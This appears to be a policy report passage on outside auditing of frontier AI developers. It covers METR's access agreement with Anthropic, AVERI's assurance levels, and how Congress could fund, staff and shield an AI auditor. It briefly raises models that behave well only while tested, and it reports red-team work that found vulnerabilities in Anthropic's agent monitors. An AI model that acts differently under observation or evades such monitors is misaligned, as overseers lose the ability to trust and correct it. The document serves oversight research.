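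### Who pays METR and who lets it in

Donations fund METR, which accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Besides access, AI companies give METR valuable free use of their models for its research.

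METR's access depends on agreements with the companies, and the terms improved in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

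*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

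Anthropic could remove so much from the November assessment because it was a separate project that began before these terms existed. METR's first reports from inside the company under the new terms will be a better test of how narrow the categories are.

### AVERI and other proposals

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that works on how audits should be done. Fortune (2026) describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from judging their own work. AVERI's main publication so far is a long paper by Brundage and co-authors at dozens of organisations.

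That paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, information security, and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors would then examine matters that the government testers' evaluations leave out, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

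Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that people can tell a brief audit from a deep one. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which they recommend as the baseline for all the most advanced AI. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AAL-4 as strong enough to verify a treaty. They also discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. A developer or model might likewise behave well only while someone is checking.

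METR's November assessment is hard to place on this scale. It ran for 11 weeks, addressed a company-wide question and used very sensitive data, so it went far beyond a quick check of one system. But METR relied on Anthropic for data, which Anthropic sometimes withheld, so the assessment was not designed to withstand deception.

AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder. METR would have refused that money. The conflict of interest matters less for a think tank than for an auditor, but AVERI's recommendations could shape the audits of those employees' companies. The Decoder also mentions the idea that insurers and large customers could demand audits if governments do not. Insurers would be useful allies because they lose their own money if a careless audit misses a danger.

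The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that developers hire to audit them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators work inside the leading companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of what an evaluator could not see or publish.

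### Objections

Developers worry first about trade secrets, but evaluators have working methods for reading secrets without publishing them. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its own staff may see. This protects the company well, but it requires the public to trust the auditor. The same is true in Illinois, because the published report will be redacted. The Act has a rule on retaining audit results, so the attorney general may be able to ask for the full version.

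Outside auditors also give thieves and spies another target. In 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from METR and later, in a second incident, probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having auditors work on the company's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces the danger because the data stay with the company. But it also lets the company see what the auditor is reading, which could discourage staff from sharing a document that embarrasses their employer.

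The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR's website lists 25 technical staff, too few to place six at each of five developers even if METR did no other research.

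METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it would have to change its policy to take an ordinary paid contract under the Illinois law. The work might go to consulting or accounting firms with less experience of AI. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for a market to develop. A legal duty to buy audits will attract suppliers, but it may not keep enough of them in the market, since a legal duty did not do so for council audits in England.

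Finally, audits can become box-ticking. Cooley (2026) is optimistic that the Illinois law will make companies demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended, and compares it to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. That will depend on how far auditors go beyond the paperwork. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and another research group did the same at OpenAI. An auditor who only confirmed that a monitoring policy existed would have missed those flaws.

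The pace of AI development adds to the problem. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in the year between audits as it used to make in two. A report on one year's compliance could describe models the company had already replaced.

### The hired auditor and the inspector general

| | Inspector general of a Cabinet department | Auditor under the Illinois law | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |
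|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The president, with the Senate's consent | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | Congress, through a separate account | The developer | Donors |
| Right to records | In federal law | In state law | By agreement |
| Changes to the report | Agency head may add comments but not change the text | The public gets a redacted version | Company may require narrow redactions |
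| How the work can end | Removal, with notice to Congress | Developer hires someone else | Company withdraws access |

An inspector general and a hired auditor both need information from the people they examine, and both know they could be removed over a critical report. Neither can order the organisation to change. The Illinois auditor may be better placed to get records, because a developer that refuses access would apparently break a law that the attorney general can enforce with fines, while an inspector general can only report a refusal.

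Congress pays for the inspector general and often has its own reasons to want the agency examined, whereas a hired auditor gets its income from the company it examines. The auditor also wants next year's contract, and many audit firms would like to sell the client other services. An auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. But there may be only a handful of AI developers above the Illinois threshold, and an auditor with five clients would lose a fifth of its business by offending one. Developers can also shop for a low price, and cheap audits tend to be shallow.

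Pressure on a hired auditor is harder to see than pressure on an inspector general, whose removal makes news. A company unhappy with its auditor can let the contract run out and hire another, and outsiders may never learn why. In one respect, though, the private auditor is safer, because the White House cannot dismiss its head, as it dismissed the head of the government's own testing centre.

METR is free of most of the pressure that comes from fees, but Anthropic still removed most of the best evidence from the November report. Anthropic could do so because it controlled the information, as it would have if the state had paid the auditor.

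## Writing the law for an auditor of AI developers

METR has no legal right to see Anthropic's records, and Anthropic could remove parts of what METR wrote. A law can fix both problems. But inspectors general kept such rights throughout 2025 while their offices lost leaders, staff and money, so the clauses on funding, staffing and closure need as much care as those on powers.

Congress could create a public office to audit AI developers. It could instead let developers hire private auditors, as Illinois does, and create a public body to inspect the auditors' work, as the United States does for company accounts. Either body would need much the same protection. To put figures on some of the choices, suppose an office has 120 staff and a budget of $60 million a year, and 80 of the staff work on audits the law requires.

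### Where the money comes from

Congress has paid for oversight and other programmes in several ways, and under each of them someone can still stop the money.

| Source of money | Example | Who can still cut or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Inspectors general of Cabinet departments | Congress, and OMB when it releases the money |
| Transfer from a body with its own income | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The bureau's director, by not asking for it |
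| Fee on an industry | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The regulator that approves the board's budget |
| Deposit in a commercial bank | Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund | The agency, by freezing the account |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the laws that protect borrowers and bank customers. To keep it out of yearly budget fights, Congress required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to give the bureau whatever its director finds "reasonably necessary" from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In 2025 the bureau's acting director was Russell Vought, who also ran OMB and had made clear that he wanted to shut the bureau down.

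On November 7, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest costs. On this reading, the Federal Reserve had no combined earnings with which to fund the bureau, because it had been losing money since 2022, and Vought stopped requesting funds. With the bureau days from running out of cash, Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the theory as a "transparent attempt to starve" it (Sweet 2025, *No, the White House can’t defund the CFPB, judge says*). Vought then requested $145 million for the first quarter of 2026, under protest.

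Two more judges agreed with Jackson. In March 2026 a California court ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, without setting an end date, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. In September an Oregon court held that the director has a duty to request money and that Vought's refusal had intruded on Congress's power over spending. The bureau has not appealed any of the three rulings, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*.

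The courts kept the bureau funded but did not get it working again. Sweet described it as largely inoperable through 2025, with most employees forbidden to do their jobs. The California order also lets the director decide how much to request, which could be very little. A law for an AI auditor could avoid this by setting a sum, adjusting it for inflation, and requiring payment on a fixed date without a request. Congress would no longer decide the amount each year, and the sum might turn out badly wrong, since nobody knows what testing AI models will cost in five years. Congress could reset the sum every few years.

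The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as a private corporation funded mainly by a fee on listed companies and brokers. *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025), by a group of academics and former board members, points out that by law the fee is not public money. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, appoints the board and approves its budget.

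In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC within a year and ended the fee. The SEC had set aside at most $100 million for the job, about a quarter of what the board was spending. The Senate's draft would also have kept the SEC from raising its own fees to pay for it (Bloomberg Tax, *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025). The plan failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled on June 19 that it would need 60 votes under the Byrd Rule, which keeps measures that are not about the budget out of bills that can pass by a simple majority (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025).

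The board then shrank without any change in the law. The SEC installed a new chair and three new members. The board's budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, and the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* forecast that staff would fall from 864 to 817. The fee fell from $374.9 million to $306 million (Accounting Today, *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*). In August the board was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). For 2027 it has adopted a budget of $350 million, which the SEC has yet to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 12% below the 2025 budget.

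These cuts are mild. The board expected to lose about 5% of its staff in 2026 and still do the inspections the law requires. The SEC lost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026), so a merger would have moved the work to an agency shrinking faster. The fee probably gave the board some protection, but less than the label "not public money" suggests.

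Fees on developers could also fund an AI auditor. The law should fix the total first and then split it by a formula, so that no developer can bargain over its share. If five developers split the invented office's $60 million budget equally, each would owe $12 million, and if one left the market, the other four would each owe $15 million. The formula should use revenue or spending on computing, because a developer can report losses for years, and a fee on profits could then raise nothing, much as the "combined earnings" theory did. The law also needs a penalty for late payment. The Federal Communications Commission, which charges phone companies and broadcasters, adds 25%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Spend About $400 Million to Fund Agency in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

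In accounting, listed companies pay the fee, but the board inspects their auditors. If a public office funded by a similar fee audited AI developers directly, the same few companies would pay for the audits and undergo them.

### Releasing the money

A law can prevent a closure like the 48-day one at CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, by making an auditor's money available on the first day of the fiscal year without apportionment. Congress has already exempted the CFPB's fund from apportionment, which is partly why Vought had to rely on a theory about the Federal Reserve's earnings instead.

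Apportionment is meant to stop an agency from spending a year's money by spring. An exempt auditor could instead send Congress a spending plan each quarter. A weaker clause would release the money automatically if OMB had not acted within ten days, but OMB could get around it by releasing only a small part of the money, as it did with CIGIE.

A reserve is a second defence against a stop in funding. The hypothetical office spends about $164,000 a day, so it would need a reserve of about $7.9 million to cover a 48-day stop. The law would also have to exempt the reserve from apportionment, or OMB could withhold it along with the office's other money.

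No reserve of a reasonable size would outlast a long lawsuit. The CFPB had used up its reserves by the time Jackson ruled. In early 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency froze the Citibank account that held the money of the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, a $20 billion programme to finance clean energy. In August 2026 an appeals court held by six judges to four that the agency had probably broken the law in ending the grants, but the groups running the programme still could not use the money immediately (Los Angeles Times, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate funds*, 2026). To survive a one-year stop, the invented office would need a reserve of $60 million, its whole budget.

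### Jurisdiction

SIGPR, the pandemic lending watchdog, lost authority over two large programmes because the words "this Act" could mean either a division of a law or one subtitle. Drafters can avoid that mistake by describing in plain words what the auditor examines, without referring to other parts of the law.

A law that defines the auditor's remit by activity is harder to escape than one that lists companies or models. The auditor could examine anyone who trains a model using more than a stated amount of computing power, or who runs such a model for customers or for their own staff. A list of companies is the easiest to write, but it goes out of date when a company reorganises. A developer can get around a list of models by retraining a model and renaming it. Similarly, some of the money for Iraq escaped SIGIR's oversight for years because it sat in an account with a different name.

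Suppose a developer moves its training to a new affiliate and leaves only a sales office in the old company. If the law named the old company, the auditor could audit only the sales office. Under the activity rule, the affiliate is covered from the day it starts training, and the old company stays covered for as long as it runs the model for customers. The clause should also cover anyone who holds the records or a copy of the model, such as a cloud provider, and any revenue threshold should count the whole corporate group. It should also apply when one company takes over all or part of the work while the old one still exists. The successor clause for USAID's inspector general did not clearly cover that case.

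A broad definition would also cover developers Congress may not have had in mind, such as a university adapting a large open model. The computing threshold will quickly become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Congress could let the auditor update it each year, but the auditor could then widen its own reach, so a court should be able to review the change. The audit should continue while the court decides.

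### Access

Government testers in the US and the UK see unreleased models only when developers agree. The European Union's AI Act instead gives regulators a right of access, enforced by a heavy fine, and an American law could do the same. The law should explicitly give the auditor access to models with their safeguards removed, internal test results, security logs, and the records behind a decision to release a model. It should also let the auditor interview staff in private.

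The penalty has to grow with the company's size and the length of the delay. A single $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year. A daily fine set as a share of revenue would make delay expensive. Congress can put pressure on a government department through its budget. Partnership for Public Service's *Five ways Congress can strengthen the independence of inspectors general* reports that when the Commerce Department restricted its inspector general's access to records, the Senate threatened to stop paying for the department's general counsel, and the department gave way. Congress could not make that threat to an AI developer, because it does not pay the company's lawyers.

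A law on auditing AI developers needs a rule for privileged legal advice, because attorney-client privilege gave the Treasury a reason to withhold documents from SIGTARP, the bank rescue watchdog. Under banking law, banks can show privileged documents to their examiners without losing the privilege against anyone else. The same rule for AI developers would remove one excuse for delay, with almost no downside.

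### Appointment and removal

An auditor with the power to compel private companies is harder to protect from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 decision on presidential removals, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency carrying out a law "against private parties" exercises executive power. An auditor who can fine an AI developer almost certainly exercises executive power too, so the president could dismiss that auditor at will.

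The Court left some room for bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and which help Congress to legislate. Congress could therefore have an auditor in the legislative branch, like GAO, investigate and report, and have an executive department impose the fines. The president could not dismiss such an auditor, but could tell the department to ignore the auditor's referrals. The limits on such an auditor's powers are also untested, and a developer would very likely challenge the first subpoena.

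Making the auditor a private corporation would not protect its members from removal. The PCAOB is a private corporation, and the Supreme Court still struck down its members' protection from removal in 2010. The Federal Reserve has an exception, which the Court based on the country's tradition of independent central banking (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026), but AI auditing has no such tradition.

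Creating the auditor under state law would also prevent the president from removing its head, because Article II does not give the president power to remove state officials. Illinois could protect the head of a state audit office as firmly as the state constitution allows. Congress could override the state's law, though, and a state auditor would probably have no access to classified findings.

At the federal level, the choice of a temporary successor may matter more than the removal rule. Jack Goldsmith argued in Lawfare that the legal limits on who may replace a dismissed inspector general are probably valid, unlike the notice rule. The law creating an AI auditor could make the deputy the acting head automatically. A president could then dismiss a critical auditor but could not immediately replace them with an ally. This would not help if the Senate later confirmed an ally, and its value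 would depend on how good the deputy is.

Congress could still add a rule that the president may remove the auditor only for cause. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck down such rules but left the agencies in place, so including one risks little as long as nothing else in the law depends on it.

### Staffing

If the invented office lost 19% of its staff, as the average Cabinet inspector general's office did by May 2026, it would have about 97 people left. Required audits would still take 80 of them, so the staff for everything else, such as surprise inspections and complaints from whistleblowers, would fall from 40 to 17, or by 57%. That percentage is the number of people lost divided by the number not committed to required audits. It changes a great deal if the required audits need more or fewer people:

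| Staff on required audits | Other staff before | Other staff after a 19% loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 37 | 38% |
| 80 | 40 | 17 | 57% |
| 100 | 20 | None, and required audits are 3 people short | 100% |

Each audit that Congress requires makes an inspector general's discretionary work more likely to be cut when the office shrinks. For AI, the discretionary work could be more valuable than the required audits, because a developer can prepare for a yearly audit but not for an unannounced one. This assumes that a shrinking office does its required audits first, which some offices may not do.

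The law could let the auditor hire directly, pay more than the civil service scale, and ignore government-wide hiring freezes. Direct hiring would avoid delays like the one SIGPR blamed on the Treasury. Congress could also set a minimum number of staff, though a hostile head of the office could meet it by hiring clerks rather than auditors. Requiring the office to publish its staff numbers every month, and to explain to Congress when they fall 10% below the funded level, would at least draw attention to empty posts.

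Courts can stop mass layoffs but are slow to undo the harm. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld a March 2025 order that kept the administration from firing nearly two thirds of the CFPB's workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In another case a judge found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary employees but did not order them reinstated, because they had found other jobs and their agencies had changed.

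*Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) uses that case to argue that judges cannot save an agency's capacity once people start to leave. It also expects *Slaughter* to make ordinary staff feel less secure, although fear was already doing damage before the ruling. In 2024, 72% of federal employees believed they could report a violation of law without reprisal, compared with 22.5% in a more recent survey. Few auditors will write a critical report if they expect to be punished for it.

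### Publishing reports and sharing services

In June 2026, the administration stopped the US testing centre, then called CAISI, from publishing its assessments, and no law prohibited this. A statute could require an AI auditor to send each report to Congress and the developer on the same day and to publish it within 60 days without needing anyone's approval. The developer could ask for cuts in listed categories, such as security flaws it has not yet fixed or methods that would help others train stronger models. The auditor would decide what to cut, label each cut with its category, and give the full text to the responsible committees of Congress.

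The labels would give readers a separate reason for each cut, which METR's November report on Anthropic lacked. But the committees would have to keep the secrets, because one leak from Congress could make developers far less open with the auditor.

Accounting law shows how secrecy rules can encourage firms to delay or to act quickly. The PCAOB must keep its enforcement cases confidential until they end. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in March 2026 that firms "slow roll" the cases to put off disclosure for years, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). That month the SEC was hiring for its own audit enforcement group, which is not bound by that rule. The PCAOB has a better rule for inspections. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, so the firm gains by acting quickly. An AI auditor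 could copy this with a shorter limit, perhaps 90 days, since a developer may replace a model within a year.

A new auditor should run its own hotline and archive and send a copy of every report to the Library of Congress on the day it comes out. Using other offices' websites and hotlines would save money, but the closure of CIGIE showed the danger of depending on them. Early in the pandemic, the Partnership for Public Service urged Congress to fund the shared reports website steadily, but steady funding would not have kept it online, because OMB was withholding the money.

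Training and data analysis are safer to share because an interruption of a few weeks does less harm, and a small office could not afford a data centre like PRAC's. The core jobs of choosing auditors, setting fees and writing the audit code should stay together, as they did under England's Audit Commission.

### The closing rule

SIGIR and SIGTARP closed when the money or assets they oversaw had run down, but AI development has no comparable end point. The obvious alternative is a fixed closing date, though the office could then close by default, as SIGPR did.

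A permanent office would continue unless Congress acted to close it. The drawback is that it could outlive its purpose. GAO could review the office every five years and advise Congress whether to keep, change or close it. If Congress would agree only to a temporary office, the law could let that office finish the audits and investigations still open on its last day.

Congress cannot stop a later Congress from abolishing the auditor. In 2025 a Senate voting rule saved the PCAOB; nothing in the board's own statute could have saved it. But the law can specify who takes over the auditor's open cases, records and staff if it closes, and who must follow up on recommendations that developers have not carried out. SIGAR, the Afghanistan watchdog, left hundreds of recommendations that nobody has a duty to pursue. A later Congress could override these provisions, but it would have to do so openly.

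### The case against strong insulation

If nobody can cut an auditor's funding, dismiss its head or close it, there may be no way to correct it when it performs badly. SIGAR's first head, Arnold Fields, resigned after a critical review by other inspectors general. With a fixed term and protection from removal, he might have stayed for years while billions of dollars went to Afghanistan. In 2006, GAO asked a panel of inspectors general, managers and congressional staff about fixed terms, and most opposed them, partly because they thought an agency needs to be able to remove a poor performer.

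SEC chairman Paul Atkins makes a similar argument about money. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he calls the SEC's oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms, counts control of the budget as a significant part of that oversight, and compares the board's fee to a tax. A mistaken finding by an AI auditor could do more damage than one by the PCAOB, because it might delay a product worth billions. But the SEC's oversight has also let it shrink the board without a vote in Congress.

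In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court added that officials who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, since they tend to answer to Congress instead, and that voters no longer know whom to blame. This is a strong objection to an auditor that can block the release of a model, because blocking a release is a government decision that benefits some people and harms others. It is a much weaker objection to an auditor that only reports, because officials whom voters can hold responsible still decide what to do with the report.

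The other danger is capture by the industry, and insulation makes it worse because a captured auditor with guaranteed money and a protected head could go on approving unsafe developers for years. The fee could lead to capture, although setting it by a fixed formula removes most of that risk. Hiring is harder to control. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the largest audit firms, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports. Someone with that background knows where auditors cut corners but may be slow to think badly of former colleagues. An auditor of AI developers would face a similar problem, since nearly everyone who understands the most capable models works, or has worked, for the companies that make them.

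Congress could bar the auditor's senior staff from owning shares in developers and from joining one for two years after they leave. Such rules shrink a pool of candidates that is already too small, and the two-year ban would mean giving up the high pay that developers offer. The ban seems worth imposing on those who sign the reports, but not on every engineer who runs tests.

A better response to poor work by the auditor is scrutiny that does not depend on the people it might embarrass. Developers should be able to challenge a finding in court, and GAO could inspect a sample of the auditor's work every three years and publish the results. A review of this kind led to Fields's resignation without reducing SIGAR's money or powers.
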